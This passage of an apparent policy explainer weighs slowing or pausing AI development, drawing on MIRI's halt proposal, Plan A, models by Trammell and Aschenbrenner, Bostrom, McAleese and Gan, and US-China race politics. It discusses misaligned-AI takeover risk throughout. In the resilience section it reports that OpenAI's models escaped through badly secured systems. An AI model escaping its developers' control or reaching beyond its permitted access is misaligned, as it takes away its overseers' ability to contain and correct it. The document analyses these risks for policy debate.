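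Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are more pessimistic about alignment research itself. According to Carlsmith, they think even today's most brilliant people aren't clever enough to solve alignment. They would use the halt to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. They compare the effort to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people against a threat they took seriously.

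Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead when they should back off. He hopes the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a complete halt.

MIRI also warns that governments may not always be able to stop AI development later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how world events and changes in AI development could make restraint harder. A government that waits for clearer proof of danger may therefore be less able to act on it.

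### Slowing down or stopping

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends partly on whether researchers need stronger AI to learn how to make AI safe. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both want AIs to do much of the safety research. They also value extra time more late in development, when the AIs can contribute more. Soares objects that people may be unable to tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake, and producing more answers doesn't help with that.

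Supporters of a halt can also argue that halting by mistake is easier to correct than building superintelligence by mistake. If researchers got stuck without stronger models, governments could allow some progress, but nobody could undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence. The argument is strong if governments can maintain the halt and end it in an orderly way.

Human enhancement is a less convincing alternative. Carlsmith expects most forms to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the techniques, create enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. One Plan A author adds that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster.

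A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that governments could make a halt last by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines needed to build new ones, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. The commenter doubts that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than half, because officials can see a chip factory but may not notice a small improvement in an algorithm, or may decide it isn't worth a diplomatic row. A member of the project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would gain more from its hidden chips if everyone else had given theirs up.

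Neither camp has an agreed test for when to go further. MIRI would have to decide when development had become safe enough to resume, and Plan A's governments would have to make the same decision each time they raised the ceiling. Under Plan A, the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Carlsmith favours setting safety standards for each new level of AI capability instead of deciding once that the problem is solved. He warns against demanding near-certainty, because people remain exposed to other dangers while they wait. On his rough figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts mainly threats to civilisation or deaths among people now alive. He thinks several years of delay could easily pass this test, but is less sure about decades.

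Someone would also have to judge whether a new model met the standard. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's secrets and keep them confidential, but China and the United States would each expect the other's inspectors to share such secrets with their own country. Plan A avoids this problem by publishing the research, though Carlsmith thinks the leading country would find that very hard to accept.

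### Objections to Plan A

The most basic objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. thezvi's collection of reactions includes one from the journalist Timothy Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible. thezvi agrees that anyone who shares this view should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, isn't sure who is right and suggests agreeing in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of them occurred, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. thezvi doubts that people would honour such an agreement, since they have already rushed past what they once called red lines.

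The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. He says alignment has improved alongside capability, and that not knowing what to do is a poor reason to stop. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that it recommends moving quickly to expert-level AI and pausing only then. That answers the comparison with 2023 but not another commenter's doubt that people could control expert-level AI. If they couldn't, the plan is to pause at whatever lower level they can control, which would leave them with less capable AIs to help with alignment.

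The writer Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism and says its controls violate at least the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. To limit this danger, the plan would open up research and spread AI among many companies and countries. Buterin credits it for that, and notes that destroying data centres would affect everyone, while other controls might let a few powerful actors shut out people they dislike. Even so, two governments would have to supervise nearly all advanced computing, and they could abuse that power.

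Critics also doubt that China would accept permanent second place or that America would give up first place. One reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement expects that an American government would take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was near and this dangerous. A takeover would undermine the plan's protection against concentrated power, which depends on many separate companies having AI of similar ability.

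## The case that slowing does not reduce risk

Some opponents of a slowdown think people exaggerate the dangers of AI. Others take the dangers seriously but think a slowdown would increase them, or would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Trump's worry that China would take the lead is an argument only against America slowing down alone. The other three arguments in this section would apply even if every country slowed down together, though one of them is compatible with a short pause late in development.

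### Getting through the danger sooner

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that halting technological growth isn't safe, because the world already has dangerous technology. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

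The reasoning appears in full in an earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level once. The chance of long-term survival is e to the power −*X*, where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Adding it up by level of technology instead gives

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) ÷ *v*(*A*) d*A*,

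where *h*(*A*) is the hazard rate at level *A* and *v*(*A*) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the risk from that stretch. If technology stops for good, the hazard rate stays above zero for ever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

They also expect greater wealth to help reduce risk. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, as pollution has in many countries. In their illustration, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

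This assumes that extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer, that safety spending can outpace new dangers, and that governments strike roughly the right balance between consumption and safety. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, points out that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

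The result also changes if the danger comes from the advance itself. If each step forward carries a fixed risk (a pure step hazard), speed makes no difference to the total. If the monthly risk instead rises with the square of speed, going twice as fast makes it four times as large for half as many months, which doubles the total.

In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the safest growth rate may be finite when hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, but they write that it is still positive if there is any state hazard at all. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes that slowing down usually makes things worse. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be positive and still well below the present one.

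Suppose, in a made-up example, that there is a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, plus a hazard from advancing of 0.4 percent a year times the square of the speed, where today's speed is 1. An advance that takes a year at today's speed carries a total risk of about 0.5 percent. At half speed it takes two years and the total risk falls to about 0.4 percent, half from each hazard. At a quarter of today's speed it takes four years and the total is back to about 0.5 percent. In this example, half speed is the safest, and stopping would be the worst choice in the long run.

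Good policy can make faster progress safer even when hazard rises steeply with speed, partly because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. The 2024 draft gives the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories there are. Each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, however. Much AI safety work looks more like protective equipment, since evaluators have to examine each new model.

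Applying the result to AI alone raises a further problem, because the paper limits it to a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, safety tools improve on their own timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Amodei thinks something similar is happening in AI. A slowdown confined to frontier AI would let vaccine research and most other protective technology continue. Opponents of slowing can answer that AI now speeds up much of that research, so slowing AI would also slow some of the protection.

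McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, did a rougher calculation for superintelligence alone, which favoured delay. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay would also prolong exposure to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which an aligned superintelligence might prevent, but the risk from these is about 0.0001 percent a year. By these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

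Comparing AI only with natural dangers favors delay, and McAleese accepts that delay also leaves people exposed to man-made ones, such as engineered diseases. But even at Trammell and Aschenbrenner's estimate of 0.1 percent a year, delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added. The weak point is the guess that each year of delay removes one percentage point of risk. Delay helps if safety comes mostly from giving researchers more time, but if it comes mostly from better technology and greater wealth, delay postpones safety too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

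### The people who die while everyone waits

About 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so anyone who proposes a delay has to count them. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, compares the choice to heart surgery, where a patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

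His first calculation covers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that limit would fall to about 33 percent.

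The choice isn't really between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety improves. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if launched today, *r* the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). The best delay, in years, is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

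or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table shows what this formula gives for a few starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

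Long delays make sense in Bostrom's model only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, people die during the delay for very little reduction in risk. If it improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a long delay isn't needed. McAleese's guesses imply that the first year of waiting would remove about 2 percent of the risk. At that rate, Bostrom's formula recommends launching immediately because it counts the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. McAleese doesn't count those deaths, and found that waiting would reduce existential risk.

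Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually longer if people value distant years less or are unwilling to gamble the life they already have. It is usually shorter if people who are old, sick or poor get extra weight, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He expects a burst of progress in safety once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the cases he considers, he therefore advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This puts him closer to Kokotajlo, who also thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, than to anyone who wants no slowdown.

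#### How a pause could backfire

He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, with less public oversight. Research might move to countries that care less about safety, or continue in secret. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capability could jump suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

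The danger of a pause depends on who imposes it. A company that leads its rivals can use some of its lead to work on safety, and its pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause. A government ban can last much longer than it should, and a global ban stops development everywhere. Bostrom sees some promise in a limited agreement between America and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors.

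Many items on the list describe pauses that are badly designed or that people evade, so they support designing a pause carefully more than they support rejecting one that would hold. The risk of a sudden jump is harder to dismiss, because a rule that covers training runs but not chip production could easily cause one.

#### Replies to Bostrom

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and Bostrom notes that his own 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile, in theory, if they reduced existential risk. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicts that people will quote the result of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as general support for acceleration. Bostrom answers that he wouldn't endorse counting only people alive today as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a sensible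 view. The paper doesn't recommend a particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that, at 58, he fears AI may kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone that age should be more willing than a young person to gamble on acceleration, but Haggstrom clearly judges the odds and the stakes differently.

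The economist Chad Jones took a position between the two. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, he found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic growth, since even unlimited wealth might not justify risking extinction. They could accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a planner would give up a lot of consumption to avoid even a small risk of extinction. Bostrom's case therefore depends mainly on medicine. He admits that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify much longer waits. Plan A involves using expert-level AI to try to develop such treatments during its long pause. If this worked, fewer people would die during the pause.

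### Handing the lead to China

President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he thought winning would help deal with the risks. He conceded that the government could put up guardrails but didn't specify them, and said people were warning about things that won't happen.

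Two weeks later, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) records that he compared the fears to climate change and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he calls hoaxes. He also refused to work with China on AI, arguing that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its technology to the other side. In Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026), he says Xi wants to get along and that China has treated America fairly in recent years, so personal hostility doesn't seem to be the reason for his refusal.

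Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the president and his allies treat the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. A joint slowdown would address Trump's worry about China but not his doubts about the dangers, so persuading him would probably take more than a Chinese promise to slow down too.

Anthropic makes a fuller case than Trump for why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI might do this work instead, which would allow repression on a far greater scale. Anthropic counts a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. A slowdown that made that lead more likely could replace one catastrophe with another, which is a serious objection to America stopping alone for years.

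The objection that slowing down would lose America's lead is much weaker against a short delay. Trump says America leads "by a lot", and a bigger lead leaves more room to slow down without losing it. Amodei estimates a smaller lead, but Anthropic's six-week delay still leaves most of it intact. Winning the race also doesn't help if the winner loses control of its own system, and in Carlsmith's illustration both countries do far better if neither races.

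A Chinese analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic's proposal for a global pause would require both America and China to take part. Trump's refusal to cooperate rules this out for now, so American companies could only slow down unilaterally, which he warns against.

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls Anthropic's position incoherent because the company wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to deny it advanced chips. China does have less reason to help a country that is trying to hold it back, but rivals have combined cooperation with export restrictions before. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating missile limits with it.

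Companies have also promoted the idea of a race for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Wang's company stood to gain from government spending on AI, but that doesn't prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't prove Amodei wrong. Whether they are right depends on how close China is and whether each side could check on the other.

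### Making society resilient instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a slowdown in research targets the wrong stage of AI progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting hospitals, banks and other organisations to adopt those products. They expect most of the benefits and harms to come during adoption, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

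On misuse, they argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the same persuasive email may be advertising or part of a fraud. They want most of the defences placed with the person who receives the email, the company that filters it and the bank that handles the payment, because each can see things the model can't. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They instead propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

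They doubt that people would hand dangerous amounts of control to an AI that hadn't first proved reliable in less important work. Audits, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns would help people stay in charge as systems improved. On this view, slowing research would give up benefits without fixing weak passwords or careless deployment. The argument applies to any slowdown in research, whether by one country or all of them. It is consistent with slow adoption and with Yaremchuk's point that companies already struggle to control the agents they have.

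The events of 2026 partly support this case and partly weaken it. OpenAI's escaped models got through badly secured computer systems, which ordinary security work could have prevented or limited. But the models did this before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

AI companies also adopt their own AI faster than anyone else does. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code, so slow adoption elsewhere may do little to hold back recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted part of this argument before the break-in. In a late 2025 joint article, they and Kokotajlo, along with several of his colleagues, agreed that AI able to do essentially all human mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years.

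Resilience also takes time to build. Software companies have to write fixes, their customers have to install them, and each new model that finds more flaws adds to the work. Someone who accepts the case for resilience could therefore still want a slowdown if AI capabilities were improving faster than defenders could respond.

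## How delay changes the probability of catastrophe: a worked model

McAleese and Bostrom each had to guess how much safer a year of research would make AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this. Gan models an imaginary AI company during the months in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, and calculates the chance that humans irreversibly lose control during that period. The calculation does not include misuse.

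### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

In Gan's main scenario, the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does, so using more of it for safety research leaves less for capability research or customers.

*F* is the capability of the company's best AI. It is 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering, and 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The speed of progress is the amount *F* rises per month. It grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the number of chips doubles the speed. It also grows with *F*, because better AI does better research. With the same chips, progress is ten times as fast at *F* = 1 as at *F* = 0.

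At full speed, the company takes *F* from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, and the square root of 8 is about 2.8, so by the end research runs about 28 times as fast as at the start. *F* therefore takes 15.1 months to reach one half, but only about three more to reach 1.

*S* stands for safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learnt about aligning, inspecting and testing AI. Gan scales it so that each increase of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute adds about 0.086 to *S*, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Extra compute helps less and less. If the company put every chip into safety research, it would have 20 times the safety compute but would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

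### The hazard rate and the total risk

The hazard rate in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*).

- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of running an AI of capability *F*.
- *k*(*F*) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed turns it into a monthly figure.
- e^(−*S*) is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety knowledge has done its work.

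For illustration, suppose *h*(*F*) is 0.02 a month, *k*(*F*) is 0.6, and *F* is rising by 0.05 a month. The step part is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the two parts add up to 0.05. If *S* is 0.693, the hazard rate is half that, or 0.025. Halving the speed at which *F* rises would lower the hazard rate to 0.0175, and stopping the rise would lower it to 0.01. But at half speed, the total state hazard over the same rise in *F* doubles, unless *S* grows enough in the extra time to offset this.

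As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of getting through safely is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

When *H* is small, *P* nearly equals *H*. When *H* is 1.386, e^(−*H*) is 0.25 and *P* is 75 percent. The AI Futures Project gives that figure for a company going at full speed, and Gan scales *h* and *k* to match it. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the full-speed schedule covers in its last three months.

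### What a year's pause would do

In the AI Futures Project's example, a cap on each company's risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan translates this into a simpler policy in which the company stops improving its AI for 12 months at the start, keeps doing safety research at the usual rate, and then resumes development as it would have without the pause. Compute stays constant during the pause.

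Gan then works backwards to find how productive safety research must be for the answer to come out at 40 percent, and gets a "fitted productivity" of 0.086 a month. Because the 40 percent is an input, the calculation can't confirm it, but working through it forwards shows where the benefit comes from.

1. Twelve months of research raise *S* by about 1.033. Since e^(−1.033) is 0.356, only 35.6 percent of every later hazard remains.
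2. The hazard still to come therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
3. The company's existing AI remains dangerous during the pause, at a rate that starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn. Over the year this adds 0.018.
4. The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40 percent.

The other rows in the next table, which are not Gan's, repeat the same four steps assuming safety research is either more or less productive. They keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent and the starting hazard at 0.00235 a month.

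| Safety productivity, relative to the fitted value | Hazard after the pause | Hazard during the pause | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.175 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 17% |
| The fitted value | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.511 | 40% |
| Half | 0.827 | 0.022 | 0.849 | 57% |
| A quarter | 1.071 | 0.025 | 1.096 | 67% |
| Zero | 1.386 | 0.028 | 1.414 | 76% |

If compute stays fixed and safety research achieves nothing, the pause is slightly worse than no pause, because the company spends an extra year exposed to its existing AI. The pause breaks even if a month of research removes about 0.17 percent of later hazard, since 0.0017 × 1.386 is roughly 0.00235. This break-even rate is only about 2 percent of the fitted productivity.

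McAleese guessed that a year of research would lower a 50 percent risk to 49 percent. In the same calculation, that rate is just above the break-even point, and a year's pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 74.7 percent. Gan's fitted value is about 36 times as high. Two people could agree on everything else in the model and still differ on whether to pause, because they disagree about whether a year of safety research removes most of the danger or almost none.

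Waiting also adds relatively little risk in this model because Gan assumes the first AI is fairly safe. A hazard of 0.00235 a month adds up to nearly 3 percent over a year, which is small only compared with 75 percent.

### Whether to pause early or late

A short pause is worthwhile if it removes more hazard later than it adds while the company stands still. At the start of the full-speed schedule, a one-month pause with safety research at its usual share removes about 0.119 of the hazard ahead and adds 0.002. The net benefit shrinks as the company advances, because there is less hazard left to prevent and the AI it has during the pause is more dangerous. After month 15.9, such a pause increases total risk.

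This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which most wants to slow down late, when AIs can do more of the safety work. Gan tests that view by modeling a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research compute into safety. If productivity stays constant and old knowledge stays useful, pausing at once is best and leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing at once is still best if productivity triples as AI improves. If instead half of the knowledge becomes obsolete by the end, the best time to start is month 2.1, but the benefit of waiting until then is negligible.

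Waiting to pause lowers the risk noticeably only when both things happen. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30 percent. On these figures, pausing too early is only slightly worse than pausing at the best time.

Tripling is only an illustration. Amodei's comparison of early alignment research with experiments on bacteria implies a much steeper rise in productivity, at least since 2023. A steeper rise would strengthen the case for waiting, provided the company could still stop before its AI reached a level too dangerous to stay at.

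### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government might want to promise the public that AI companies won't exceed a certain level of risk in any month, and that the country won't fall too far behind. Gan asks when a regulator could guarantee both.

The first promise caps the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month. Divided among three frontier companies, that is about 1.6 percent a month each, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent. At full speed, the hazard rate passes the cap after 13.1 months and ends at 1.20 a month, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

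The second promise is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the American frontier. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods.

The two promises conflict if safety research is too weak. Gan shows this by looking only at the final AI.

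1. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To get under the ceiling, researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At the fitted productivity, with every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total comes to 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 the deadline allows.

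If research is less than about 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the fitted value, even 30 months aren't enough, and no rule can satisfy both promises. The true minimum must be higher, because step 3 leaves no compute for building the final AI.

#### What happens when research disappoints

Suppose the regulator enforces the ceiling anyway by slowing the company just enough to stay under it. At the fitted productivity, the company finishes within the allowed delay. At half that productivity it uses 25 months of lead, and at a quarter it uses 52.

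The extra months can also increase the total risk. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, Gan's ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 95 percent because the company spends years just below the limit. At a monthly hazard of 0.0492, 30 months add up to a total hazard of 1.476, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on monthly risk does little to limit the total unless the number of months is also limited. Gan notes that a budget for the total would bound the probability directly.

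These figures assume that the full-speed risk is 75 percent at any level of research productivity. The risk might instead be higher when productivity is lower, because the company learns less along the way. If the underlying dangers stay the same, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent, but keeping to it still means missing the deadline by a wide margin.

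#### Learning first

Gan also describes a policy, called learn-then-replay, that does keep both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its AI. It then follows the original full-speed schedule exactly a year late.

This works because compute quadruples during the year. When development resumes, the company needs only 12.5 percent of its compute to progress as fast as it would have with 50 percent a year earlier. The other 87.5 percent can stay on safety work. By the end, *S* reaches 4.74, just enough to bring the last step under the ceiling. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

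At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and at the fitted productivity, 2 percent. Both figures are far below the 40 percent in the earlier example, although both policies delay the company by a year. The difference is how the company uses the year and its compute. In the earlier example, it kept only 5 percent of its compute on safety, and its compute didn't grow.

Customers receive no service for 30 months, so they lose all of its value over the first two years and 13 percent over five. The five-year loss is much smaller because customers get the most capable AI halfway through, running on far more compute. A company without customers would also have no revenue, yet in Gan's model its compute still doubles every six months. Somebody else, presumably a government, would have to pay for the chips.

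A regulator could choose a milder version if it could rule out any productivity below the fitted value. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose about half of the value over two years, but 4.1 percent over five years. The risk of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

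Either version takes some of the safety compute from customers. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on what share of compute customers will get once the company has finished developing its AI. If that share is large enough, taking compute from customers now loses less value than delaying the end of development. Otherwise, capability research should give up some compute too.

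### Rules about compute

Several of the AI Futures Project's proposals regulate the use of compute instead of the hazard rate. Under such rules, the regulator knows roughly when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. A regulator that caps the hazard rate knows roughly how dangerous each capability will be but not when it will arrive.

Gan compares the proposals by setting each to use exactly one year of lead. The table shows how many percentage points each proposal takes off a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the proposal raised the chance.

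| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter as productive | Safety research improves with total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Older AI models for research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

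The two pauses are equally long, but at the fitted productivity, the one that moves compute into safety does more than four times as much good. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause doesn't move compute into safety. It is easier to enforce, but if Gan is even roughly right, it should be very short.

The ceiling looks poor in two columns of the table and best in the third. In Gan's model, the company meets the ceiling by slowing down late, which helps only if late safety research is especially productive. A company could instead meet a ceiling by learning early, as in learn-then-replay, so the table tests only one way of complying. The AI Futures Project also expects a cap to encourage measures that the model leaves out, such as safer AI designs.

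Minimum compute shares lower the risk in every column. But if safety research had no effect, they would raise it by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Gan's regulator must choose a rule before learning how productive safety research is, but a real regulator could revise the rule as evidence came in. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that can be revised in this way.

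In the model, people learn about a new technology in two ways. They learn by doing when they build or deploy more of it and see what happens, and by waiting when side effects appear or research progresses while the technology stays at its current level. Doing is risky because nobody can reverse what has been built or deployed, but waiting postpones the benefits.

The regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does. The company also gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may develop the technology by each date, and the regulator adjusts the limit as new information arrives. The company can do as it likes below the limit.

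Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however strongly its interests favour the technology. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. A company that goes as fast as the limit allows is following the regulator's own plan. If it goes more slowly, it has found a reason to wait, and because it is keener on the technology than society is, waiting must be good for society too.

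They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that provides that guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is useful because a company may not take a limit seriously if it expects the government to change its mind. The results still hold when people can use the time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

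The regulator has to work out the best path from its own information to set the limit, because the theorem doesn't specify how fast AI should progress. The regulator therefore still has to estimate the danger and the productivity of safety research. The second part of the argument also applies better to a lone company than to a race, because a company that expects a rival to build the same dangerous system might respond to bad news by speeding up.

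### How far the results depend on the inputs

The 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured them. The project offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

Other people give much lower figures. Gan cites Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction, or 10 percent on one version of the question. The 75 percent figure assumes that companies go from automated coding to expert-level AI at full speed, so it isn't strictly comparable with these. Someone could accept it and still put the overall risk much lower, because they expect slower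 progress or government intervention.

If the year's pause in the central example removes the same proportion of the hazard when the starting risk is lower, it cuts a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, a 10 percent risk to about 4 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. Even that last reduction, about 3 percentage points, is well above the 0.1 to 1 point needed to pass Carlsmith's rough test. With McAleese's much lower productivity, the pause would cut a 5 percent risk by only about 0.04 points and fail the test. A low estimate of the danger is therefore not enough by itself to reject a pause on Carlsmith's test, though low safety productivity can be.

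Gan also repeated the main calculation with the risk set at 25, 10 and 5 percent. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stayed the same, but only because Gan lowered the ceiling along with the risk. At 5 percent, the ceiling is 0.0018 a month, far stricter than the original 0.0492. A government that accepted the lower risk estimate but kept the original ceiling would find its promises much easier to keep.

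If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, because researchers have more time to learn. Under learn-then-replay, customers then lose 43 percent of five-year services, because they go without for 48 months.

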